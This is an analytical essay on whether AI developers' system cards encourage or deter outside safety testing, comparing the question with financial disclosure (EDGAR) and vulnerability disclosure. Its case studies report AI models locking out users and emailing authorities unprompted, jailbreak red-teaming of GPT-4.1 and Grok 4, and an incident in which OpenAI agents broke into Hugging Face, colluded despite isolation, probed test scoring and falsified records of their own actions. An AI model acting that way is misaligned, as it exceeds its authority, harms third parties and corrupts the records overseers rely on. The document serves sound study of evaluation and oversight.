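Legal risk can keep outsiders away from a topic even when the test is easy to run. Many image generators have no published child-safety evaluation, and an outsider could test one by typing a prompt. But trying to make a system produce child sexual abuse material could be a serious crime. *L* then outweighs any likely reward, so readers can infer little about how well the safeguards work from the lack of outside evidence.

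A model's prominence also affects how much outsiders test it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found that outsiders evaluate American models most, followed by Chinese ones, and they think popularity is the main reason. The publisher's formula predicts this. However, their sample favours well-known models, so it may exaggerate the pattern.

### What published evaluations leave out

A tester deciding whether to repeat an evaluation or treat its topic as covered needs to know how thorough the evaluation was. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports dating from 2023 to early 2025 and found this information mostly missing. Only seven gave any details of the evaluators' access and resources, such as time, computing and funding. Only three gave any details of how the evaluators were selected and paid, and all three came from developers.

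Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators: METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test advanced models, and the UK government's AI safety institute. All seven scored zero on selection and payment. The scores measure what a report includes, not how well the evaluators worked, so a careful evaluation could still score zero. Newer reports may be better.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance of a biological failure. A clean result from tests with a 60% chance of catching it should lower her estimate to about 15%. An outside evaluator with months of work and a version without safeguards might have that chance of catching the failure. An evaluator with a week and an ordinary account might have only a 10% chance, and a clean result should then lower her estimate only to 28%. If the report omits the evaluator's access and time, she can't tell which estimate is right.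 She may move to another topic because she wrongly believes biology has been well tested.

Selective publication can weaken a result just as much. Suppose the developer hires three evaluators, each with an independent 60% chance of catching the failure, and publishes only one clean report. If the failure exists, at least one evaluator will miss it 78% of the time. The researcher should then lower her estimate of the probability that the failure exists only from 30% to 25%, even though the published evaluation was honest and competent. She can make this adjustment only if she knows how the developer chose the report.

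Missing access details also cause trouble when an evaluator finds a failure. If the evaluator tested a version without safeguards, someone with an ordinary account may be unable to reproduce the result. They then can't tell whether the developer has fixed the problem, the safeguards block it, or the original finding was wrong.

Of the 50,461 results that the *Evaluation Cards* database tracks at the finest level, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For the pairs that both developers and outsiders reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied an average of 17%.

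Poor documentation of test settings makes it harder to refute a developer's claims. When Reuel and colleagues compared scores from different organisations for the same model and the same measure, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. If such disagreements are common and the settings are unknown, a developer can attribute a contradictory result to a different setup. Outsiders then gain less from contradicting a claim, and poor documentation protects the claim even if nobody hides a bad result.

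### Less time and more private evidence

Outside scrutiny may become harder as AI development speeds up. A study that takes three months is useful for another nine if the model stays current for a year, but for only one if a new version replaces the model after four months. Developers' documents may also refer more often to evidence that outsiders can't see, because developers have more trade secrets and stronger security reasons to protect them. One existing example is OpenAI's self-improvement test, which is built from the company's own failed experiments.

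Developers may also become less candid. If the dangers grow and governments seem ready to act on them, an honest report could harm a developer more than it does today. Even a developer that wants to be honest may write a poor report if it has to finish it before a rushed launch.

One reply is that AI tools will speed up testing as well. If they cut the three-month study to one month, its results would still be useful for three of the model's four months. The tools could also help developers repeat their experiments and read far more of a model's output before they write a card. As the stakes rise, governments, competitors and the public also have more reason to read the documents closely and to pay for outside checks.

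This reply works best for tests that an outsider can run alone. Faster tools don't help her check a claim based on private evidence unless the developer shows that evidence to someone she trusts. They also may not help much with timing if the developer keeps its best models for its own staff. Reports on a fixed schedule, such as quarterly, would ease the launch-day rush and could cover models that the public can't use. Tests that work across models would also stay useful when a new version comes out.

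If critics attack a weak system card more harshly than a competitor's failure to publish one, developers learn that publishing nothing is safer. Critics can reduce this problem by asking competitors that published nothing whether they have the same fault.

### Why coverage can't settle the question

A higher count of published outside tests for models with detailed system cards wouldn't show that the cards encouraged testing, because the developer's prominence could explain both. A well-known developer can afford a team to write detailed cards, and its models attract testers because so many people use them.

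Adjusting for popularity might not be enough when comparing models' documentation with how much outside testing they get. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that popularity explains less than 1% of the variation in how deep open-weight models' documentation goes, and that the developer's identity matters much more. Researchers would therefore need to compare several models from the same developer, because a company's reputation could affect both how it writes its cards and how many testers it attracts.

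Outside testing can also prompt developers to disclose more. If outsiders keep publishing jailbreaks, a developer has good reason to add a chapter on jailbreaks to its next system card. Someone who compared only the amount of disclosure with the number of outside tests might wrongly conclude that the disclosure led to the testing.

The number of published evaluations is also a poor measure of how much testing researchers do, because tests that find nothing often go unpublished. Suppose 100 researchers test a model for biological failures, and each has a 15% chance of finding one. If they publish only failures, about 15 papers appear. The developer's next model is safer and comes with an accurate card, and each researcher's chance of finding a failure drops to 7%. If all 100 test it anyway, about seven papers appear. Someone counting papers could conclude that the card deterred researchers,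 even though the same number tested both models.

### A comparison that could settle it

A disclosure rule that binds only some developers would offer better evidence. Researchers could count outside tests of each developer's models before and after the rule took effect, and see whether the change was larger for the developers it binds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, might allow this comparison. Neither the transparency index nor the two studies led by Reuel makes it.

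The result could depend on whether researchers compare absolute or percentage changes. Suppose tests of models from developers bound by the rule rise from 40 to 60 a quarter, while tests of other developers' models rise from 10 to 15. The first group gained 15 more tests than the second, which would suggest that the rule encouraged testing. But tests in both groups rose by 50%, so the rule may have had no effect. Researchers would have to choose the measure before they saw the data.

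They would also need to count tests that found nothing. Applications for research access could help, as could public registers where testers describe a study before they begin it. They would also need an archive of what each developer had published at each date, because developers sometimes change documents without saying so. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures such changes in safety frameworks.

Even then, the developers not covered by the rule would be an imperfect comparison group. They are probably smaller, and their models may attract different testers. The two groups also share a limited supply of testers. If the rule draws ten testers from developers it doesn't cover to those it does, the gap between the groups grows by 20, although the total number of testers hasn't changed. And with only a dozen or so major developers, a single scandal could hide the rule's effect.

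Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing topics within each developer. If a rule requires developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks but not about bias, researchers could compare outside testing of the two for the same models. If disclosure diverted testers from catastrophic risks to bias, there would be less testing of the former and more of the latter, with a similar total.

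A developer could run a cleaner experiment without waiting for a law. For example, if it had 20 sets of test code ready to publish with its next system card, it could release ten chosen at random at launch and the other ten three months later, announcing both dates in advance. If outsiders did more work during those three months on the topics with published code, the code would be the likely cause. However, some of the difference might come from testers postponing work on the other topics until that code was released. The experiment would also measure only the effect of publishing methods, not the effect of publishing reassuring results.

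## Records from finance and software security

A disclosure rule that takes effect at different dates for different companies would help show how published documents affect outside research. Finance has had such a rule. Between 1993 and 1996, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) moved company filings online in ten groups, and economists have since measured how investors and analysts reacted. Software security has less tidy data but a much longer debate about how much to reveal about a system that strangers will attack.

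In both fields, outsiders investigate organisations that publish only part of what they know, and gain from what they find. Securities analysts study companies and publish earnings forecasts. Short sellers bet that a share price will fall, so they profit from revealing bad news. Vulnerability researchers look for security flaws and earn credit or money by reporting them. The payoffs of short sellers and vulnerability researchers are closest to the publisher's, since finding nothing wrong earns them little.

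### Why free filings could help or hurt research

Suppose a share trades at $100, and a thorough study would show it is worth $110. The study costs $6 a share, so an investor who does it and trades on the result can make up to $4 a share. Then the company's filings become free to read online, and a quick look at them shows the share is worth at least $106. Many people look, and the price rises to $106. The study would now reveal only another $4 of value, which is less than its $6 cost, so nobody does it.

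Gao and Huang (2018), in *Informing the Market*, attribute a version of this argument to Dugast and Foucault (2018), but cite Kim and Verrecchia (1994) for the opposite possibility, that easier access makes research cheaper. If free filings cut the cost of the study to $3, the study is worth doing even at a price of $106. In a 2015 model by Goldstein and Yang, research also grows for another reason. When filings resolve one question about a company, cautious investors face less risk overall, so they become more willing to research and bet on the remaining questions.

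### Firms that disclose more have more analysts

The early evidence favoured the view that disclosure encourages research. In *Corporate disclosure policy and analyst behavior*, Lang and Lundholm (1996) used ratings of companies' disclosure from the Financial Analysts Federation's reports for 1985 to 1989. Companies with more informative disclosure had more analysts following them, and those analysts made more accurate forecasts and disagreed less. But a company's prominence could explain both its disclosure and the number of analysts following it, just as an AI developer's prominence could explain both how informative its system cards are and how many outside tests its models receive.

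*Stock Performance and Intermediation Changes Surrounding Sustained Increases in Disclosure* follows 97 firms whose disclosure ratings rose. The number of analysts covering them also rose, even after adjusting for earnings, risk, growth and size. According to the paper, however, it is difficult to draw clear causal conclusions. For example, a firm might start explaining itself better because it expects good news, and the good news would also attract analysts.

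### The same rollout, opposite results

Before 1993, people who wanted to read a company's filings could visit one of three SEC reading rooms, which typically held one or two paper copies of each, or pay a data vendor. *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?* (Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng, 2020) reports that one vendor would have charged $145 in page fees for Ford's 1994 annual report. The SEC's electronic system, EDGAR, replaced the paper copies, and soon anyone with an internet connection could read the filings for free.

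EDGAR changed who could easily read companies' filings, but not what the SEC required in them. The closest AI equivalent would be a searchable archive of every system card and test result, which would lower *c*. A new section reporting reassuring results would instead mainly change what testers believe.

Gao and Huang compared firms before and after their scheduled move to EDGAR, using firms in other groups as controls. After the move, the average firm gained analysts, their forecasts became more accurate, and share prices reacted more strongly when analysts revised them. Gao and Huang also studied the trades of 77,795 households. Once a company had joined EDGAR, these investors' purchases in the weeks after an earnings announcement better predicted its later share price. The return over the next three months associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in their net buying was 1.1 percentage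 points higher than before EDGAR. The improvement came mainly from investors who had traded over the internet, although they made up only 12% of the sample, which makes it more likely that the online filings were the cause.

Chang and colleagues studied the same rollout and found that firms lost analysts.

| | Gao and Huang | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 5,212 listed firms | 2,158 firms that joined EDGAR and 2,158 matched controls |
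| Compared with | Firms in other groups, already online or not | Similar firms not yet online |
| Period | April 1991 to May 1998 | Four quarters before and after each firm joined |
| Start date for the first four groups | Scheduled date for electronic filing | 17 January 1994, when free online access began |
| Change in analysts per firm | +0.22 (about 9%) | −0.16 (7%) |
| Share price reaction to analysts' forecasts | Stronger | 11% weaker |

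The different start dates probably don't explain the conflict, because Gao and Huang repeated their analysis with the January 1994 date and got similar results. The mix of firms may explain some of it. The SEC moved many of the largest firms first, which left few similar offline firms for comparison. Only 87 of the 510 firms in the first two groups had a valid match, and the average firm in Chang and colleagues' sample was worth $199 million, compared with $861 million for all listed firms. Gao and Huang's longer period could also matter if analysts reacted differently in the first year than later.

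Both studies covered thousands of firms and used a rollout schedule that the firms did not set, yet their results conflict on whether the number of analysts rose or fell. A similar study of a dozen AI developers would be much less likely to produce a clear answer.

They do agree that forecasts became more accurate. Chang and colleagues found that the average error in short-term forecasts fell by 24% and that analysts' excess optimism roughly halved. The changes were larger among analysts with more reason to slant their forecasts, such as those whose employers had other business with the company. Chang and colleagues conclude that analysts had less incentive to slant forecasts once investors could check them against the filings.

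Losing some of those analysts may therefore have done investors little harm. Similarly, if AI developers published full test settings, readers could more easily check outsiders' claims of failure. Researchers might then publish fewer but better reports of alarming results, and someone who only counted the reports would miss the improvement.

### More reading, less digging

Outsiders' research also affects share prices, and managers can learn from those prices. If investors who have studied a market bid up a company's shares, its managers may decide to build another factory. Goldstein, Yang and Zuo (2020), in *The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies*, found that companies' investment became 20% less sensitive to their share prices after they joined EDGAR. Using a related measure, Bird, Karolyi and colleagues (2021), in *More is Less*, found a fall of 36.9%. Both groups conclude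 that outsiders did less research into things that managers didn't already know. In Bird and colleagues' data, the fall came mainly from frequently traded shares. Investors can hide their trades more easily in such shares, so they had the most to gain from private research into those companies.

This evidence is indirect. Companies could also raise money more cheaply after joining EDGAR, and that alone might have made them pay less attention to their share prices. But Goldstein and colleagues found that cheaper capital mostly benefited value firms, whose worth lies mainly in their existing business, while sensitivity to share prices fell more in growth firms. Institutional investors, especially those that actively research companies, also reduced their holdings. These results make the research explanation more convincing.

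Goldstein and colleagues also explain how this can fit with Gao and Huang's results. Gao and Huang measured all the information in forecasts, trades and prices, including what people had learned from the filings, while Goldstein and colleagues tried to isolate the part the company didn't already know. The total can grow while that part shrinks if people spend more time analysing filings and less on original research.

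For AI safety, research that uncovers new information matters most. A more detailed system card might lead to more articles about the card, more comparisons between developers and more reruns of published tests. If the people doing this work would otherwise have searched for failures the developer didn't know about, the developer would learn less despite getting more attention.

Gomez found in *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure Dissemination on Information Asymmetry Among Investors* that free access to filings through EDGAR widened the information gap between more and less sophisticated investors, particularly for companies with long, complex filings or few analysts. A safety report of more than 200 pages probably also helps an experienced red teamer more than a newcomer.

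### Security by obscurity

A company that puts its accounts online doesn't usually help anyone break into it. Software documentation can, because attackers read it too.

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Relying on secrecy instead is called security by obscurity, and most security specialists now reject it. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that hiding a design can help, because if two systems have the same strong protections, attackers need more time to break the one they know nothing about. But a company that treats secrecy as its main protection may feel safer than it is, and outsiders have less chance to find its mistakes.

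The opposite view, often summed up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", also has conditions. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only if people actually study it and developers fix the flaws those people find. Publishing design details lowers *c*, but it doesn't reward anyone for looking. It also makes the search easier for attackers, although secrecy can deter honest testers before it deters attackers, as in Park and Park's model.

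In their history of anonymised data, Hall and colleagues describe how companies and governments once published sensitive records after removing names, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Some experts doubted this, but organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers had identified people in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. The researchers could test the claim because the data were public, but publication also exposed people's private lives, and nobody could undo it.

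Security engineers can give testers useful information without revealing every detail by publishing a threat model, a statement of which attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which it does not protect against. Hall and colleagues find that AI research has paid less attention to this last part.

With such a statement, a tester would know whether a gap in a system card was deliberate and, in advance, whether her finding would contradict a promise. Suppose a developer states that its safeguards should stop a novice with an ordinary account from getting help with a biological weapon, but not an expert who retrains the model. A jailbreak that works for novices would then have a higher *b* because it refutes a specific claim. An attack that needs retraining would have a lower *b* because the developer has already admitted that it would work.

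### Deadlines, and what happens when search gets cheap

Vulnerability researchers commonly report a flaw privately and publish it after a delay. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential model of this delay by Arora and co-authors. In the model, a coordinator sets a deadline for publication, and the software vendor decides when to release a patch. If the coordinator publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw before users have any protection. Without a deadline, the vendor has little reason to hurry. The best deadline therefore lies between these extremes, and the industry settled on 90 days, with a possible extension of 30.

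The deadline also protects the researcher's reward. She has to wait, and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime, but the vendor can't stop her from publishing once the deadline passes. AI bounties that ban publication even after a fix remove the incentive of publishing.

It is less clear how much disclosure improves software overall. Landolt and colleagues cite Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities makes software substantially better. They also cite a model by Canann in which disclosure helps only if flaws are so easy to find that attackers would attack even without disclosure, and if enough users install the patches.

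Landolt and colleagues argue that AI agents can now cheaply and independently find a flaw that someone else has already found, and that turning a published patch into a working attack now takes hours instead of days or weeks. If so, withholding the details of a flaw gives less protection than it used to.

Whether withholding design details protects users depends on how fast attackers and the vendor work. Suppose attackers need 20 days to find a flaw without the details and 5 days with them, while the vendor needs 10 days to find and fix it. The vendor then finishes first only if it withholds the details. If AI makes attackers ten times faster, they need 2 days without the details and half a day with them, so they finish first either way. Secrecy then no longer protects users, although it still makes honest testing harder. But if AI also cuts the vendor's time to 1 day, the vendor again finishes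 first only if it withholds the details.

The argument therefore depends on whether fixes speed up as much as attacks. Landolt and colleagues expect fixes to lag, because vendors have to test each patch and then wait for users to install it. They propose that AI developers release a powerful new model to defenders before everyone else. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. When Landolt and colleagues modeled the release options, early access for defenders worked better than immediate public release or no release.

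That result rests partly on estimates of AI capabilities from a panel of language models, so its exact numbers should be read with some caution. It also concerns access to models rather than safety documents. An independent researcher would benefit from such a scheme only if the developer counted her as a defender. Otherwise she would start later than the testers the developer had chosen, and they would already have found some of the failures she might have discovered.

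### How much carries over to AI

The main difference from finance is how people get paid. An investor who discovers that a company is in trouble can bet against its shares and then publish, and her profit grows with the amount she bets. A researcher who finds a jailbreak usually can't do this, because some developers have no publicly traded shares and a single jailbreak will rarely move the share price of a company as large as Google. The researcher depends instead on readers, editors and employers who care about the result. If a developer's document makes her finding less surprising to them, she can't make up for their lower interest by betting more.

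Company filings also follow common rules, so investors can compare one company's figures with another's. System cards mostly don't follow common rules, so researchers would still have to work out whether two developers had measured the same thing. An archive of cards would therefore save researchers time, but probably less than EDGAR saved investors.

Flaws in ordinary software are often easier to confirm than flaws in AI models. An attack on ordinary software often works every time, so the vendor can repeat it and see the problem. An AI model may give a dangerous answer only 2% of the time when given the same prompt. If the developer tries the prompt 20 times, there is a 67% chance that it sees no failure, and it may tell the researcher who reported the problem, in good faith, that she was wrong. Yet if users made 100,000 similar requests a day, the model would give about 2,000 dangerous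 answers.

The same problem makes fixes hard to verify. After a claimed fix, a researcher would need about 150 clean attempts to rule out, with 95% confidence, a remaining failure rate of 2% or higher. Each attempt with a dangerous prompt could also trigger an account ban. If the developer published its own failure rates and number of attempts, both sides could compare equivalent figures, which would reduce disputes over whether a fix worked.

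The two sides may agree on what the model did but not on whether it was a failure. If a model writes a persuasive political essay when asked, one reader may see a dangerous capability and another a useful tool. Vulnerability researchers have fewer such disputes when a threat model specifies what the software should prevent. Without a threat model, a developer can dismiss a finding as intended behaviour, which lowers *b*.

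Fixing a flaw in an AI model also differs from patching software. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install a patch, but it may only be able to block the reported prompt while close variations still work. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than software security, because weaknesses in AI and biosecurity are both hard to fix. A 90-day deadline makes sense if it pushes the developer to produce a fix. If no fix exists, publishing the full attack after 90 days mostly helps attackers, although disclosing that the attack exists could still warn users.

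Coordination is harder when several models share a failure. Suppose one jailbreak works on models from five developers, and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five fix it in time is only 33%, so a researcher who publishes after 90 days will probably expose at least one unprotected model. If she waits for the slowest developer, she loses the benefit of a deadline. She also has more reason to worry that someone else will publish first, because shared failures are bigger news.

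A researcher who finds a flaw may not even know whom to tell. Hall and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised private training data. The researcher could notify the developer, the owner of the data or the people the data describe, and these parties' interests may conflict.

Once a developer or its competitors know exactly which questions a safety test contains, they can train a model to pass the test without making the model safer. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this problem in security. Publishing the test makes outside research easier at first, but later passing results are weaker evidence of safety. A researcher can still gain by showing that a model passes the published questions but fails reworded versions. A developer could limit the damage by publishing its method and some example questions while keeping the rest for future tests, though outsiders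 would then have to trust the results on the hidden questions.

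## Cases: safety documents and the outside tests that followed

Counts of outside tests rarely show why anyone ran them, but testers often explain their reasons when they publish. A case is good evidence that a document encouraged testing only if the testers cite it, ran the test after the document came out, and probably wouldn't have run the test otherwise. The last condition is the hardest to check. For example, a company that tests every popular model may quote a system card in its report even though it would have tested the model anyway.

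### An admission that outsiders copied

In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page system card for its Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *System Card* that the Anthropic document was nearly three times as long as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On page 44, Anthropic warns that Opus 4 may act against its users. In some tests, Anthropic gave the model access to a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction such as "act boldly". The model then often locked the users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it was working for a simulated drug company, found evidence of fraud in a clinical trial, and wrote to US regulators, copying in a news organisation. Anthropic published the instruction used in this example, which told the model to follow its conscience even against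 normal procedures. It said earlier models had also behaved this way, though somewhat less readily.

By 31 May, the developer Theo Browne had built SnitchBench, which measures how often AI models report wrongdoing to people outside the company they work for. Willison (2025) reports in *How often do LLMs snitch?* that the card inspired it. Browne copied Anthropic's instruction word for word and used a similar story about a drug company hiding deaths in a trial. He gave each model incriminating documents and tools for writing logs and sending emails. Another AI model then read the records and counted attempts to reach government agencies or the media. A full run cost about $10.

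These are the results with the copied instruction and an email tool:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it contacted the government |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 100% |
| Grok 3 mini | xAI | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | Anthropic | Just under 75% |
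| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Just under 75% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Alibaba | About 45% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | Just over 25% |

SnitchBench meets all three conditions. Without the card, Browne would not have had the wording and probably would not have had the idea. The card lowered *c* because the instruction and the story were ready to use. It also meant that a result for Claude alone would not have been new, but the same test could still produce new findings about other developers' models.

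The results also support Anthropic's comparison with its older models. Opus 4 contacted the media in 80% of runs and Sonnet 4 in 50%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did.

It is less clear that the behaviour is a failure. Willison ran a version of the test himself, apparently once per model. Opus 4 emailed regulators, DeepSeek-R1 emailed regulators and newspapers, and o4-mini wrote only to the company's own compliance and legal staff. He concluded that most capable models will do something like this if given such an instruction, clear evidence of a crime and a way to send email. If so, SnitchBench mostly measures how closely models follow an instruction that a business can leave out.

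The card alone may not have been enough to attract this attention. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* traces the public reaction mostly to a tweet by Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, about the section. The same card contains admissions less suited to a tweet. For example, when Anthropic showed Opus 4 a long, invented conversation in which an assistant took harmful actions, then asked it for harmful advice, the model complied about 25% of the time, almost exactly as often as earlier models. That weakness may be more useful to an attacker, but it is a less interesting story than an AI model reporting its employer to the authorities.

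### Releases without a card

If gaps in disclosure attract testers, a model with no card should attract many. Three releases in 2025 give some idea of whether that happens.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Eight days later, SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming tools, published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), which gives the lack of a report as a reason for testing. SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated attacks on a chatbot for an imaginary financial firm. With GPT-4.1, the chatbot failed two to three times as many tests as with GPT-4o, depending on the prompt. This comparison favoured GPT-4o, because SplxAI had designed the original prompt for it. GPT-4.1 did much better with a new prompt, which took SplxAI four to five hours to write, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI keeps its full list of attacks secret, so nobody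 else can repeat the test exactly.

SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 after its release and cited the missing safety document, but it would probably have tested the model anyway. In July it ran a similar number of attacks on xAI's Grok 4, and SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) cites Grok's antisemitic output on X as the reason. Both reports also showed that better prompts could fix many of the failures. SplxAI sells a tool for improving prompts, so it gains from testing any popular model, whether or not the developer has published a safety document.

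The newsletter article *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* attributes several other tests of GPT-4.1 to OpenAI's decision not to publish a safety report, including one led by the researcher Owain Evans. This account is second-hand. Evans's team trained the model on insecure code and then looked for bad behaviour on other subjects. A safety report would not normally cover that, so the test may have had little to do with OpenAI's decision.

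xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, also without a card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Outsiders tested the model quickly, though mostly for other stated reasons. An anonymous tester examined it on 10 and 11 July and published *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) to alert "relevant parties". The post mentions the missing card, but as a sign that xAI had done little red teaming. Holistic AI's *Proactive AI Governance Could’ve Helped the Grok 4 Launch* starts, like SplxAI's report, from the antisemitic output, which Nolan attributes to an earlier version of Grok. Promptfoo's *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025) cites growing use by businesses.

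These tests and ordinary users' discoveries led xAI to act and to disclose more. By 15 July it had added simple keyword filters, but the anonymous tester found that they stopped none of the methods in the post. Users had also noticed that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the new ones.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, six weeks after the release. The outside tests could not have been a response to it, but a commenter under the anonymous post showed how a developer's claims can make an existing result more important. xAI had said that it relied on safeguards to prevent biological and chemical misuse, and that Grok 4 robustly refused harmful requests. The commenter argued that if the safeguards didn't work, xAI had failed at something it claimed to do. Before that, a reader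 could dismiss the same result as a matter of brand image, and another commenter did.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published the card about three weeks later, and told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Promptfoo tested the model in 39 categories, but again gave growing use as its reason.

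The missing document mostly prompted demands that Google publish it. Transformer complained that nobody outside the company could know whether Google had run any safety tests. In August, British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI (Fortune, 2025). A journalist or politician can point out a missing document in an afternoon, without testing anything, and a broken promise by Google is news in itself. The omission therefore rewards critics more reliably than testers, who still have to find a failure.

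SnitchBench was later run on Grok 4, which had launched without a card. Martelletti's forum post *What Happens When Your AI Assistant Starts Snitching?* reports that the model contacted the authorities in every run and the media in 80% of runs. These figures are second-hand, but the case suggests that one developer's admission can do more to get a competitor's model tested than the competitor's lack of a card does.

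### An inquiry by invitation

Outsiders can do little to investigate some failures with a published document alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible. Only OpenAI had the full records of what its agents did and wrote during the attack.

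OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. All three published their findings on 26 August. METR and Redwood published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), although *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) refers to reports from two independent firms.

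The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered. The questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive the security breach was and how the company planned to prevent another one.

The Decoder lists the access that METR says a thorough independent investigation would need. The inquiry had some of it:

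| What METR says investigators need | What they got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the agreed questions didn't cover training |

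OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators asked how it had chosen them and noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they had already seen. The investigators substantially revised their report as a result. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, its conclusions would have depended on a selection that the investigators didn't yet understand.

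Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models on the records. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. The version they gave OpenAI had more than 100. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts they describe in the text.

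According to their report, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified parts, which matters to anyone who relies on such records in a later inquiry.

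These findings have two limitations. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also used the inquiry in its own report, so comparing the two reports can't show what the company would have published without the outside investigators.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as US transport accident investigators.

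By the reading rule, this case provides little evidence about published documents, because the investigators needed access that only OpenAI could grant. Although they were unpaid, their position was closer to a contracted evaluator's than an independent researcher's. An independent researcher who reads the report and wants to reproduce the behaviour can't run the main model.

### Failures that nobody looked for

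A document that deterred testing would leave much less evidence than one that prompted it. Suppose a developer reports that a risk is low, outsiders move on to other subjects, and a serious failure is discovered a year later. Researchers who chose other projects after reading the report probably didn't publish their reasons. News coverage will focus on the harm and whoever found the failure, not on the people who might have found it earlier.

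Many such failures may never become public. Suppose 20 reassuring sections go untested and three of them conceal a serious failure. If ordinary use exposes one hidden failure in five within a year, the expected number of public cases in that year is only 0.6. By contrast, nearly every successful test that a document encourages leads to a public write-up.

Even if a missed failure came to light, it would be hard to tell whether a safety document had discouraged outsiders from looking for it. In its Grok 4 card, xAI calls the risk of malicious use generally low, partly because of existing controls on weapons materials, and says it didn't evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities. If someone later found a serious nuclear risk, it would be hard to blame the card for the lack of earlier tests, because legal risk and a shortage of expertise would have kept most outsiders away from the subject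 anyway.

The Hugging Face incident has a similar problem. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, two months before the attack. No outsider is known to have warned of this, but the main model was internal, so a reassuring document can't have deterred them. To identify cases of deterrence, someone would have to ask researchers, preferably before the failures became known, which tests they had considered and dropped.

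### The price of candour

Anthropic's admission brought it unwelcome attention. Dubach thinks the outrage came mostly from people who misunderstood how specific the conditions were. SnitchBench partly corrected the focus on Anthropic by showing that models from Google and xAI did the same thing, but by then many people already associated the behaviour with Claude.

xAI gave its critics a number to use against it. In its safety framework, it had set a limit of 50% on how often a model could be dishonest in a particular test. It then published a rate of 71.9% for a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and released the model anyway. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* uses the company's own figures to argue that it broke its rule. The main complaint was that xAI released the model and made excuses for the result, not that it published the figure. But a developer deciding what to put in its next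 card may notice only that the published figure led to the criticism.

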